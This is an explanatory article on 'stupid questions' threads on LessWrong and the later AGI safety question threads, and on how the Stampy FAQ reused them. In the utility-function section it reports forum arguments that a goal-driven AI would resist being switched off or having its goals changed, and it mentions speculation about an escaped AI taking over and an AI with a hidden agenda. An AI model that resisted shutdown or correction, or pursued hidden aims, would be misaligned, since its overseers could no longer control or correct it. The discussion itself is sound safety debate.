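# Stupid questions threads on LessWrong and in AI safety communities

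## Why would a specialist forum need a thread for stupid questions?

A stupid questions thread is an open thread (a post where people can raise any topic in the comments) whose rules invite basic questions and forbid mocking them. Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of advanced AI, began running these threads in 2011. In June 2022 the practice spread to AGI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes caused by artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks).

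LessWrong dates from 2009, and much of its shared vocabulary comes from the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk. Regulars often assume that readers know these essays. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to his essay on "inferential distance" alone. A regular can use that phrase without explaining it, while a newcomer has to look it up, ask, or read on without understanding it. Every post, comment and user also has a karma score, which rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes, and a comment's score can visibly drop below zero. A forum also expects due diligence, meaning that people search and read before they ask. *No, You Need to Write Clearer* (2023), a post for people who write about AI safety, says that LessWrong has a reputation as a place for fully written-up ideas more than for quick feedback.

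These habits spare regulars from answering the same question every week, but they also make it awkward to ask what a word means in an ordinary comment section. People there can misjudge how well they have explained something, and readers who are lost may not say so.

### The explainer's error

*The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) gave evidence that people overestimate how well others can discern their internal states. Liars in the studies thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and people who felt disgust thought it showed more than it did. The psychologists attributed this to anchoring, in which someone trying to take another person's view starts from their own vivid experience and adjusts too little for the fact that the other person does not share it.

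Boaz Keysar, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied the same kind of error in what people mean by their words, which is closer to a forum's troubles than lies and disgust are. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had speakers say ambiguous sentences aloud, each time trying to convey one particular meaning, and then estimate whether the listener had understood it. The experiment used 40 pairs and 16 sentences, according to Schonwlad's university news story, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. Twelve sentences were grammatically ambiguous ("Angela shot the man with the gun") and four had a single ambiguous word, such as a typist's "letter". The speakers knew beforehand that the sentences were ambiguous.

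Yudkowsky (2007), in *Illusion of Transparency*, reports that speakers thought listeners had understood them in 72 percent of cases, when listeners had actually understood in 61 percent. Speakers mostly erred by thinking they had been understood when they hadn't. They believed this in 46 percent of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but doubted they had been understood in only 12 percent of the cases where the listener had understood. (Schonwlad instead gives 46 percent as the share of misunderstandings among the cases in which speakers felt understood. Only Yudkowsky's version fits the totals, because 88 percent of 61 plus 46 percent of 39 is about 72.) Listeners didn't notice the misunderstandings either, and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

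Keysar and Henly also played recordings to people who knew the intended meaning but had not spoken the words themselves. These overhearers expected listeners to understand in 56 percent of cases and did not systematically overestimate. Knowing the intended meaning therefore cannot fully explain the error. Keysar suggests that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how difficult their words are for others.

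Yudkowsky wrote about this research in October 2007, before LessWrong existed. His simplest example is another of Keysar's studies, in which Mark dines at a restaurant that June recommended and leaves her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the subjects who had learned the meal was bad, 59 percent thought June would hear sarcasm, compared with 3 percent of those who had learned it was good. June gets the same message either way and knows nothing about the meal, so the subjects were attributing their own knowledge to her.

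Four days later he added the listener's half of the problem. In *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007) Yudkowsky recalls a chat channel in December 2002 where he had been preaching that useful thinking is a disguised form of Bayesian inference, the revision of probabilities in the light of evidence. One enthusiastic listener went around telling people that Bayes was "the secret of the universe", which was Yudkowsky's own phrase. Then this listener got stuck on a point. Yudkowsky explained the prerequisites, which did not help, and kept going back until he reached Bayes's theorem itself:

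p(b|y) = p(y|b) × p(b) / p(y)

Here p(b|y) is the probability that a fruit is a banana given that it is yellow, and p(y|b) is the probability that it is yellow given that it is a banana. The listener kept mixing up the two, which can be very different. If a crate holds ten bananas, nine of them yellow, and 27 yellow lemons, and nothing else in it is yellow, then p(y|b) is 0.9, but p(b|y) is 9 out of 36, or 0.25.

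Yudkowsky concluded that he had made two mistakes at once. He had assumed that the listener understood his words as he meant them, and when the listener repeated his sentences in a slightly different order, he had assumed that the listener meant what he would have meant by them. In a double illusion of transparency, the explainer and the listener both wrongly think that the point was understood, so neither sees any reason to check. LessWrong users discussed the post again in October 2011, in a series called Rerunning the Sequences, so the idea was circulating on the site in the year of the first stupid questions threads.

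One commenter on the original post gave a less flattering explanation for such failures: people who say they can't explain something often don't understand it themselves and have been manipulating symbols without knowing what they mean. Another added that the thing may be nonsense. Neither remark refutes Yudkowsky's story, but both are relevant to a specialist forum, because a basic question there can test the expert's understanding as much as the novice's.

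*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022) measured how often something close to the double illusion occurs, using 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers who sat back to back. Each speaker said twelve phrases, each with four possible meanings. For example, "What have you been up to?" could be an accusation of infidelity or plain curiosity. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but believed they had done so 85 percent of the time. Speakers estimated the listeners' success at 70 percent. In 61 percent of cases both sides believed that the exchange had worked, and in 48 percent of those cases both were wrong. Listeners' confidence correlated with their accuracy at just 0.17, so trusting only the confident answers would not have helped much.

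These percentages do not carry over to a forum, because picking up a tone of voice is a different task from following an argument, and the people in each pair could not reply to each other. Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly to one-way communication, such as emails and lectures, and only tentatively to conversation. A long essay on LessWrong is one-way communication until somebody comments on it.

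Even explainers who suspect they have lost their audience tend not to go back far enough. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) discusses the number of steps of argument between a claim and what the audience already accepts. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because the physicist has absorbed a history of science in which simple theories won. Most other people find the remark only mildly interesting, so the biologist takes them for idiots and comes across to them as arrogant. Yudkowsky writes that in the failures he has seen, the explainer usually goes back one step when two or more are needed.

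He traces the habit to human evolution. Hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people had no writing and shared nearly all their background knowledge, so nobody had to explain more than one new concept at a time. This account is conjecture, but the observation about explainers does not depend on it. He also notes that an explainer who announces that the audience is a dozen steps behind will seem condescending. A question thread avoids this problem because the asker names the missing step, so the explainer does not have to presume that anyone lacks it.

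### The asker's fear

Questions could easily clear up confusion, but people often don't ask them. The standard explanation comes from research on pluralistic ignorance, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes as a situation in which the members of a group systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behavior. In this case, many people are privately confused, and each assumes the others are silent because they understand.

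*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024) describes a professor who pauses during a complex lecture to ask whether there are any questions. The students are bewildered but look composed. They glance around to see how their classmates are reacting, and nobody raises a hand because nobody wants to be embarrassed in front of the professor and their peers. Each student knows that they are silent because they fear asking something stupid, but assumes that the others are silent because they understand. Each therefore concludes that they alone are lost, which makes asking seem even riskier.

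In Miller and McFarland's 1987 experiment, students given a confusing text did not ask about it. The explanation for their silence is plausible and widely cited, but a direct replication is hard to find. Keysar's finding that speakers overestimate how well they are understood deserves more confidence, because Lau and colleagues reproduced it with new participants in another language.

Philosophers disagree about whether the confused student is reasoning badly. Bjerring and colleagues argued in 2014 that people in such situations often have good reason to give other people's behavior more weight than the knowledge that their own behavior is misleading. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* replies that the student should suspend judgment about what his classmates understand. His own silence is misleading, and unless he has some reason to think he is unique, he can't rule out that theirs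 is too.

Even if a newcomer stops believing that he alone is confused, he may well stay silent, according to the same paper, because he is still unsure whether anyone shares his confusion. He also risks as much embarrassment as before. This suggests that telling newcomers "others are confused too" will help less than making it safe to ask.

A website also differs from a lecture hall because its readers mostly cannot see each other. Miller describes a separate variety of pluralistic ignorance in large groups, including online communities, where members have to judge the group from the people they can observe. Those most willing to speak tend to be those who most embody the group's norms. He cites a 1972 study at Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal people on campus were the most vocal. A newcomer to LessWrong sees comments by people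 who have read the Sequences, but not the people who gave up halfway through a post. That sample alone could lead the newcomer to overestimate the typical reader's knowledge, even if nobody is hiding confusion. Applying Miller's account to LessWrong in this way is a small extrapolation.

### What a thread can change

The rule against mockery makes asking less risky. The name of the thread also helps, because someone who posts under "stupid questions" has already conceded the worst that an unkind reply could say. Readers, including those who never post, see several strangers asking what a term means and can no longer assume that everyone else knew.

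Questions help explainers by showing where a reader got lost, which may be several steps before the part the author took care to explain. An author can't learn this from a reader who repeats the explanation in the right words. In a public thread, unlike a private chat, other regulars also read the answers. If they resemble Keysar and Henly's overhearers, they will judge an answer's clarity better than the person who wrote it, and they can add the step it skipped.

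However, an answer is itself a new explanation and carries the same risks. An asker who replies that it makes sense now is giving the kind of feedback that misled Yudkowsky in 2002.

A thread can't help readers who wrongly believe they have understood, because they have no question to ask. Partial knowledge may make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) played recordings to Italians who knew neither Spanish nor Chinese. The listeners saw a translation of each sentence and had to choose which of four things the speaker meant by it. With Spanish speakers, they were right 40 percent of the time but thought they were right 80 percent of the time. With speakers of a Chinese dialect, they were right 26 percent of the time, no better than chance, and thought they were right 54 percent of the time. Hearing the more familiar-sounding language raised their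 confidence more than their accuracy, so they overestimated themselves by 40 points instead of 28.

If technical prose works the same way, the readers most at risk of misunderstanding without noticing are those who have read a few of the essays and recognize the words. A complete beginner at least notices being lost. Ren and colleagues point out that people who overrate their understanding may seem to have followed, which leaves the speaker no opening to clarify. In Yudkowsky's chat, the misunderstanding became fully clear only when the listener had to solve a problem about a yellow fruit. A stupid questions thread relies on readers to ask and doesn't give them problems to solve, so it could miss misunderstandings of this kind.

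## How did the LessWrong threads work from 2011 to 2017?

LessWrong user Costanza opened the first stupid questions thread at the end of 2011. He addressed it to anyone who had made "at least some effort" to read the Sequences but was still confused, and perhaps a bit embarrassed. He also invited basic questions about science and technology, because people on the site tended to assume a good deal of knowledge of both.

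Costanza required answerers to guide askers respectfully to a helpful resource, so a link could count as an answer, and required askers to be "appropriately grateful". Everyone had to presume good faith until somebody showed bad faith. Anyone unsure whether a question was relevant was to ask both the question and whether it was relevant. Askers were expected to try the Sequences first, where Costanza thought the answers probably were, but they didn't have to find the right essay alone.

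### What people asked

Some of the first questions were the kind Costanza had in mind. One reader asked for a summary of the evidence for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had written that the debate over it should have ended fifty years ago, but the reader had found only two arguments for it in his essays and thought one of them "depressingly weak".

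Another reader could not follow a comment that Vladimir Nesov, a regular, had made about gods. The comment had nine upvotes and no objections, so the reader wondered whether everyone else had understood it. The karma score worked much like the calm faces in the silent lecture hall described in research on pluralistic ignorance, where confused students assume that their classmates understand.

Several questions were about AI. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to see a "friendly" superhuman AI built. Yudkowsky had proposed that such an AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One user asked why the programmers would make it serve humanity's values and not just their own. Some of the replies were jokes, but one user who answered seriously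 more or less conceded the point. The only sane reason this user saw for choosing humanity's volition was to reassure people who might otherwise stop the programmers. The user argued that if the programmers truly want everyone's values to count, an AI that follows their own volition will bring that about anyway, and that if humanity's volition turns out to favor jerks, the programmers' own would have been the better choice.

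Someone else asked how "intelligence", "rationality" and "optimization power" differed in LessWrong usage. One answer defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. A user then supposed that an AI could double its power by tripling its resources, which would cut its intelligence by a third under this definition. After ten such steps, the AI would have 1,024 times its original power but less than 2 percent of its original intelligence, so it might be able to take over the world and still count as very stupid. Another user checked a published collection of 71 definitions of intelligence and found that only two mentioned resources.

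Answers could also go wrong in the way that research on explainers would predict. One asker, who claimed to know nothing about computers beyond turning them off and on again, wrote, "don't assume I know anything, okay?" They asked how anyone knew that AI was possible, and how a machine improving itself would know which parts to change. The reply made the useful point that a machine need not be conscious to be dangerous, but it used the phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" four times without defining it and referred the asker to a field called "metaheuristics".

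### Round 2 and the rule against sneering

In the first half of 2012, OpenThreadGuy posted *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 2*, which repeated Costanza's invitation word for word, with his permission, and proposed one thread every three months. Rounds 3 and 4 followed on 7 July and 27 August, only seven weeks apart.

Askers in Round 2 could push back when an answer failed. One had read Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics (the study of what moral words mean) twice without finding the point, and asked whether anyone would "dare" summarize them. When someone did, the asker admitted to not understanding the summary at all and listed the sentences that were unclear. The asker suspected that the expected answer to one puzzle was "Löb's theorem" (a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs), but could only almost see why. The asker wrote that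 a second attempt helped a lot.

The regulars then disagreed among themselves. One user recommended a highly upvoted summary by Richard Chappell. Another user explained that, on Chappell's reading, calling an action right means roughly that it promotes certain ultimate goals. These are the speaker's own goals, but that isn't part of what "right" means, so the speaker can consistently hold that other people should promote them even if they don't want to. A critic doubted that Yudkowsky meant this and thought it was a useless way to define moral words anyway, comparing it to a definition of "yummy" that makes people wrong about whether they enjoy root beer.

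The first question in OpenThreadGuy's thread was about what practical things everyone should do to live longer, not about the Sequences. One answerer listed not smoking, exercising, avoiding obesity and driving less aggressively, then added, "Don't they teach this stuff in high school?" Someone replied that this sentence was patronizing and "especially inappropriate in a thread about asking stupid questions". They said schools did teach it, but mainly seemed to aim to scare pupils about sex and drugs and avoid complicated explanations, so LessWrong was a better place to ask. The answerer defended the advice, saying it can't be obvious when so many people smoke or are obese. Somebody else pointed out that what is obvious to the public is probably very different from what is obvious to a LessWrong reader. Nobody had to delete anything, and the argument moved on to whether the advice was useful.

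The same thing happened in 2013, when one user told another that a condescending tone went against the spirit of the thread because it would make people believe they'd lose status by posting. In both cases an ordinary participant enforced the rule in public and explained why, so other readers could see that someone would object on their behalf. They wouldn't have seen this if a moderator had quietly deleted the comment. Two examples aren't enough to tell how often sneers went unchallenged.

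People who answered questions got less protection than those who asked them. In the 2013 thread, one user recommended introducing yourself to the stranger in the next airplane seat and telling them how excruciating it would be to sit in silence. Another user said this would fill them with rage. The first user took this well, thought it over and withdrew the advice, but others asked the second user about therapy or wrote "Sucks to be that person."

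### The threads get bigger and broader

That 2013 thread was the largest of the general ones. A user called gothgirl420666 opened it on 13 July and took the format from r/Fitness, an exercise forum on Reddit with a weekly "Moronic Monday" thread for embarrassing questions. gothgirl420666 reasoned that LessWrong's ideas were probably at least a little harder to grasp than weightlifting, so the site could use something similar. The thread drew 854 comments, compared with 305 for the ordinary open thread that began two days later. These totals don't show how many questions people asked, since a single argument, such as one about airplane manners, can produce many comments.

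One participant complained that the questions so far were "insufficiently 'stupid'" and asked how to talk to strangers. Others asked how to flatten a T-shirt before folding it, why anyone cared about anthropics (reasoning about what follows from the fact that you exist to observe something), and how exactly an AI that had escaped human control would take over the world. The person who asked about AI wrote that people seemed to skip straight from the creation of a hostile AI to its rule over the world, and that it wasn't clear that superhuman intelligence would bring superhuman power to something with few resources or allies.

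Some answers taught a method along with the fact. One asker reasoned that since about a third of people are Christians, many of them very smart, Christianity deserved at least a 5 percent probability, which seemed enough to revive Pascal's wager (the argument that even a small chance of heaven or hell should decide how you live). A reply compared widespread belief to an alarm that goes off for earthquakes but also for every passing car. What matters is the likelihood ratio:

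Pr(E|H) / Pr(E|not H)

Here H is the hypothesis that a religion is true, and E is the fact that many people believe in it. If people would believe in a false religion almost as readily as a true one, the ratio is close to 1 and E is only weak evidence. With a ratio of 1.1, for example, a starting probability of 1 percent rises to only about 1.1 percent. Another user objected that if you knew only that an overwhelming majority were religious, you should move toward religion, and that any distrust of the majority has to rest on other evidence. The two points are compatible, since the ratio depends on what else you know about why people believe.

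About two and a half weeks later, another user opened a follow-up thread, citing the first one's 800-odd comments. RomeoStevens started another on 13 January 2014, which drew 298 comments. On 27 October that year, drethelin (2014) wrote in *Stupid Questions (10/27/2014)* that it was "past time" for the next one. That thread drew 263 comments.

By then the invitation had dropped Costanza's conditions. Askers no longer had to have read anything, be grateful, or worry about relevance, and answerers no longer had to point to a resource. Drethelin welcomed any question that might seem "obvious, tangential, silly or what-have-you" and asked people to respect those who were trying to fix their ignorance.

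The questions in *Stupid Questions (10/27/2014)* were accordingly mixed. The top question, with 31 karma points, was still about the community. JoshuaFox asked for concrete gains from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. People reported losing 15 pounds or finding jobs that paid 15 or 25 percent more. Qiaochu_Yuan, who reported the weight loss, had already warned that such stories prove little, because workshops that push people into extreme changes will produce some spectacular successes, and the failures are harder to notice. People may also attend when their lives are going badly and would have improved anyway.

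A student called somnicule, who had no degree yet and no work experience, asked how anyone gets a first job. The first suggestion was to ask family and friends. Somnicule had hesitated to do that but, on reflection, saw no real reason to hesitate. Other people asked about index funds, fear of insects, and how often to wash jeans. A doctoral student who had come to hate genomics asked for advice on leaving, and whether this was the wrong place for "this kind of moaning". Someone asked where else to take questions about sex, since LessWrong felt "a little too public", a concern that a rule against mockery doesn't address.

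One user objected to the threads' name. They had avoided the thread for some time, apparently because of the word "stupid", and suggested "simple", "quick" or "naive" questions instead. Another user replied that the word reassures people that they won't lose reputation by asking something obvious. The first user accepted this but thought the name still put some readers off. Both could be right, because the name may make asking safer and also drive away people who could answer. The user who defended the name pointed out that earlier threads had drawn hundreds of comments, but this shows only that enough people took part, not whether the name kept others away.

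### Good answers with nowhere to go

Answers were hard to find once the next thread had started. In the same October 2014 discussion, a user, apparently Evan_Gaensbauer, proposed collecting the best ones in a single post, perhaps titled "Frequently Asked Stupid Questions, and Answers". NancyLebovitz had already done something like this for practical skills that people had never learned. The proposer was unsure how to pick the best answers except by upvotes, whether to include only generally useful ones, and whether quoting someone's embarrassing question elsewhere required their consent. Two people replied that privacy wasn't a problem. One said that anything posted there was already public, and the other agreed as long as the collection stayed on LessWrong.

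That reply is correct about access, but it doesn't address what the asker agreed to. A person who admits ignorance among others doing the same may not want that admission in a reference work. Leaving out the usernames would have solved most of this problem. The invitation to *Stupid Questions January 2015* (2015) instructed "future monthly posters" to tag the thread so that people could find it, and included no such collection.

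The January invitation became the standard one. It told people not to be shy, since everyone has holes in their knowledge, and called admitting ignorance "a noble thing". Like the invitations of 2011, July 2013 and October 2014, it addressed embarrassment or mockery and did not mention the illusion of transparency. Treating these threads as a remedy for that illusion is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

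Under this invitation, the threads ran roughly monthly until February 2017. In January 2015, someone asked what to do about a guest who had dominated a New Year's party for four hours. In *stupid questions april 2015* (2015), a user wanted help finding less harmful replacements for bad habits. In *stupid questions may 2015* (2015), another user proposed storing energy by pumping seawater into reservoirs on top of cliffs. They learned that utilities already do this, usually with fresh water, and that it makes up the vast majority of the world's grid storage. In another monthly thread, someone asked about ironing a cotton shirt, because each section wrinkled again while they ironed the next. In the same thread, a young man who was worried about AI and had little money to give asked whether he could help with research after a few years of study.

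Nobody seems to have given a reason for stopping the threads. The series depended on some user remembering to post the next one, so it could end without anyone deciding to end it. The site was also less busy. In one of the last threads, a user explaining why LessWrong had disabled downvotes mentioned that floods of poor comments from newcomers had been more common "when LW was more popular". Fewer newcomers would have meant fewer basic questions, but this is a guess about why the threads stopped. The format returned to LessWrong in June 2022 for questions about AGI safety.

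Other forums run similar threads. The Motte, a discussion site where much of the talk is about the culture war, has a weekly one. *Small-Scale Question Sunday for December 11, 2022* (2022) invited anyone with "a dumb question" they were embarrassed to ask in the main thread. There is no evidence that the series descends from LessWrong's. In one of these Sunday threads, someone who had heard people call LessWrong a cult asked about it. They were bothered that so many of its terms were used nowhere else, and that its articles kept referring to other articles, which referred to still others.

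## How did the AI safety threads work, and what did Stampy do with them?

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which argued that AGI would very probably kill everyone. Two days later LessWrong user Aryeh Englander opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* (2022). Englander had several questions about Yudkowsky's post but had not asked them there, for four reasons. Englander avoided conflict and did not want to risk getting yelled at by Yudkowsky or anyone else, found strong personalities intimidating, and did not want to appear dumb or uninformed. Englander also lacked the time and energy for the amount of due diligence that people seemed to expect before any question.

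Politeness alone would not have solved that last problem, so Englander let people ask without first looking for an answer, whereas Costanza had expected them in 2011 to try the Sequences first. Answerers were not to berate anyone for skipping the search. Anyone who had spent even a short time on LessWrong knew enough to ask.

Englander also encouraged people to post questions they had heard from others, and not to mention it if they thought a question was misguided. The stated purpose was to build up a FAQ, but Englander admitted he also wanted to make it hard to tell who was actually confused, since some people would be asking on behalf of others. This let people ask their own questions without admitting ignorance, whereas the name "stupid questions" only makes ignorance easier to admit.

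Critics had to phrase their objections as questions, asking "but what about XYZ?" instead of calling AGI safety concerns "crazy fearmongering because XYZ". This gave answerers some of the protection they had lacked in the older threads. Answerers were supposed to explain things directly if they could. A link alone was better than no answer, but a short explanation with a link was better still, because someone who got lost in one essay may not get much help from another.

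Downvotes can embarrass people who ask questions, even if nobody leaves a rude comment. Englander considered banning downvotes on questions but settled for asking people to avoid them in all but extraordinary cases, even when they suspected trolling.

The thread drew 526 comments, nearly three quarters as many as "AGI Ruin". One person asked the kind of question that is hard to put to an intimidating author: how could anyone justify Yudkowsky's level of certainty, when his brain is small compared with the world and most predictions about the future have failed? The main answer compared AI to rockets, which explode unless engineers take great care. On this view, AI will be safe only if someone finds a specific way to make it safe. Yudkowsky would have heard of any promising method, because the field is small, and he knows of none.

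The answerer then listed reasons to disagree, such as thinking that AI is a long way off or that existing proposals could succeed with more work. Another user added that the field was growing quickly and had explored only a small fraction of the possible ideas. One reader found the explanation helpful but still wasn't sure that an AI pursuing its own goals would want to kill people. The answerer also said that "my knowledge begins to run out" at the question of whether people could build AIs without a utility function.

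On 23 June another LessWrong thread invited "half-baked" AI safety ideas, with a counterpart on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Its title suggests it was for people with rough proposals rather than questions.

### A basic question that divided the answerers

Somebody else in Englander's thread had asked about utility functions directly: why assume that any AGI can meaningfully be described as a utility maximizer? Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

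EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) × u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of an outcome o, p(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. An action with a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50 percent chance of nothing scores 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain outcome worth 4.

The question matters because some arguments for expecting catastrophe assume such an agent. In the same thread, one user imagined an AI whose only goal was to learn new mathematics. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, because it would then learn less mathematics.

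The asker pointed out that humans, who are among the most intelligent things known, don't fit the model well. Neither do organizations such as the United Nations, despite their combined intelligence. The asker suggested that an intelligence might be better described as a collection of tools and behaviors.

One answerer replied that every machine learning system built so far is a utility maximizer, because training adjusts the system to minimize a "loss", a measure of its errors. They added that humans evolved to maximize reproductive fitness. Another user objected that the optimizing happens during training, and that it isn't obvious the finished system is maximizing anything.

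Another answer was that an AGI might not start out as a utility maximizer but would turn itself into one to make more progress toward its goals, unless, for example, one of those goals was not to modify itself. Someone asked why humans and organizations don't do the same. The reply was that a human who wanted to would read LessWrong and try to become more rational. Another user thought that a person who wants to do something specific would be far better off practicing it.

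Other people argued that an agent with circular preferences could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. A trader can swap the agent's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for the original apple, leaving the agent three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The answerer who raised it argued that a capable AI would notice the problem and repair its preferences, and that an AI that couldn't do so was "not the AGI we're afraid of". That argument covers only the most dangerous kind of AGI, though the question was about any AGI.

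The answerers also disagreed about whether humans are utility maximizers. One said that humans constantly optimize a reward function that changes from moment to moment. Someone replied that such a function could explain any behavior. Another answerer told the asker, "You're right", and gave humans as an example of a general intelligence that isn't a utility maximizer. This answerer thought the danger was that somebody at FAIR, Facebook's AI laboratory, would eventually build a utility maximizer to raise the company's share price. Another user objected to using FAIR as "a symbol of villainy", saying its staff were well-meaning people whom the safety community needed to reach.

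One answerer called the question excellent and added a reworded version to Stampy, the FAQ run by volunteers around Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The answerer conceded part of the asker's point by making the new version about superintelligence instead of AGI, because progress in language models had made it seem likely that a weak AGI could exist without maximizing anything. But they still expected highly capable systems to become maximizers, since maximizers are harder to exploit and tend to protect their own goals.

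Later work supports more of it. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions that may be false. It disputes one such assumption in the argument for "completeness", the requirement that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone who can't compare two careers may not be as easy to exploit as the fruit buyer. *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, rejects the argument that advanced AI must act like an expected utility maximizer to avoid exploitation.

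Stampy's editors have also moved toward the asker's position. In AISafety.info's *Will an AI's utility function change over time?*, they call it "a matter of debate" whether AI systems will maximize a utility function at all. In *What is an expected utility maximizer?*, they list humans, other animals, natural selection, and stochastic gradient descent (a standard training method) as things that are not utility maximizers. The last two are on the list because they choose among small nearby changes instead of searching for the best option overall. This list contradicts the thread's claim that training makes every machine learning system a utility maximizer. A newer introductory article, *AI may pursue goals*, presents superintelligent tools and superintelligent agents as two possibilities.

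According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the editors try to represent all the major positions when researchers disagree. The entry that mentions the debate over utility functions does not do this, because it covers the debate in one closing sentence. Readers of Englander's thread see the arguments on each side but have to decide for themselves which of the confident answers to believe.

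### Seven more threads in a year

People in Englander's thread had asked for a regular version. From July 2022 the Stampy volunteers provided one, reusing Englander's text with permission, under the title "All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)". LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* page gives these figures:

| Opened | Days since the previous thread | Comments | Karma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
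| 7 June 2022 (Englander) | – | 526 | 229 |
| 16 July 2022 | 39 | 132 | 84 |
| 8 September 2022 | 54 | 48 | 22 |
| 1 November 2022 | 54 | 106 | 68 |
| 26 January 2023 | 86 | 82 | 40 |
| 8 April 2023 | 72 | 89 | 57 |
| 8 May 2023 | 30 | 44 | 34 |
| 20 July 2023 | 73 | 41 | 38 |

The seven later threads drew 542 comments in total, only 16 more than Englander's alone. The volunteers had promised a thread every month but posted one about every two months. Only the May 2023 thread came a month after the one before. It drew half as many comments as the April thread, but the July thread drew even fewer after a gap of more than ten weeks, so the drop in May may not mean that people had run out of questions.

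The user plex opened the September thread, Miles the November one, steven0461 the April and May 2023 ones, and smallsilo the last. The volunteers also posted the April 2023 thread on the EA Forum, with the same text. The July 2023 post on LessWrong was a link to the EA Forum version. The LessWrong totals therefore miss part of the discussion.

As of April 2026, LessWrong's tag page listed no later thread in the series. Users apply tags by hand, so a later thread could be missing, but all seven earlier ones are listed. The newest item under the tag is a separate post from November 2025, in which a user asked for help "in layman's terms" to speak with an "SI" about the way of the Tao. It had one karma point and no comments, though a question that unusual might not have done much better in a thread.

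The series kept most of Englander's rules. In the November thread, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* (2022), Miles required no previous knowledge of AGI safety and told people they didn't have to search before asking. He dropped Englander's suggestion to post other people's questions, but people could still ask questions they thought they knew the answers to. One of the 2023 threads included seven questions from anonymous askers. The third asker wanted to know whether AIs could be anything but utility maximizers, since most existing programs, such as calculators, just carry out a finite series of steps.

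The advice on links changed most. Englander had preferred direct answers, but Miles recommended linking to the relevant answer on Stampy as a great way to help "with minimal effort". If that answer was poor, the answerer could improve it for later readers. This makes sense for a FAQ, but it is riskier for the asker, who may need an explanation that addresses their particular confusion.

An exchange in Miles's November thread shows the risk, although its links did not go to Stampy. Someone asked why an AI that only answers questions would be dangerous, and one reply was just two links. The asker read both, but got lost in the first where a model without self-awareness seemed to notice something about itself. The second offered only an analogy, without showing that it applied. In a separate exchange, another user warned that such an AI might have a hidden agenda. The asker asked why anyone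 would expect that, and a reply sketched how it could happen with a system strongly motivated to answer well. The asker got this explanation by asking a follow-up question, which a reader of a static FAQ can't easily do.

### How Stampy used the questions

In 2014, LessWrong users had wondered whether they could republish good answers from a stupid questions thread without the askers' consent. Miles's volunteers settled this in advance by announcing in each thread that they would use its questions and answers for Stampy, and telling people to post only if they were happy with that.

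In one 2023 example, someone asked whether AGI safety makes sense only to people who share its leading researchers' worldview, which the asker described as secular, materialist and committed to the idea that minds are computations. The first person to reply answered "No", arguing that an AI doesn't need to be conscious to kill people. A Christian user agreed. They did not expect God to let the world end completely, but pointed out that the Holocaust had happened, so things could still go very badly.

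Stampy's editors began an answer in a shared document and invited comments from the original asker and the Christian user. The Christian user thought a line about God not allowing "complete extinction" might also cover other kinds of permanent doom, then decided this was probably too much detail. The user also doubted that coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for giving an AI humanity's values, would protect religious people's values, because a culture's values could change by reasonable-seeming steps into something its members would once have found horrifying. The editors probably would not have thought of all this alone, and they could check their draft with the people who had prompted it.

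The volunteers worked mainly on the Discord server for Miles's YouTube channel. Some worried that serious people would dismiss a site called Stampy, so the developers built a more professional version, first at Alignment.Wiki and later at AISafety.info. In a 2023 funding proposal, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team named Miles its quality control manager and Steven Kaas leader of the writers. Plex had kept the project going for two and a half years, and several developers worked on it in their free time.

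Both volunteers and paid editors wrote the FAQ. In two "distillation fellowships", small teams of editors each spent three months improving and expanding the answers. The proposal reports fellowship grants of about $46,000 from SHfHS, a funder of work on existential risk, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship. The team had also asked Lightspeed for a larger sum to pay developers, but had not received it.

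After the second fellowship, the team announced a soft launch of AISafety.info in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023), with 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. The team hoped that LessWrong and EA Forum readers would find faults before a full launch on Miles's YouTube channel. It had already noted that the site could do harm if it convinced people that AI will be powerful but not that it is hard to make safe.

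### The chatbot and the money

Several hundred answers cannot cover every question, so the team built a chatbot for the less common ones. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot first looks for a human-written answer on the site. If there isn't one, it searches a curated collection of AI safety articles and posts for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes a summary. The user sees the summary with links to the sources. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

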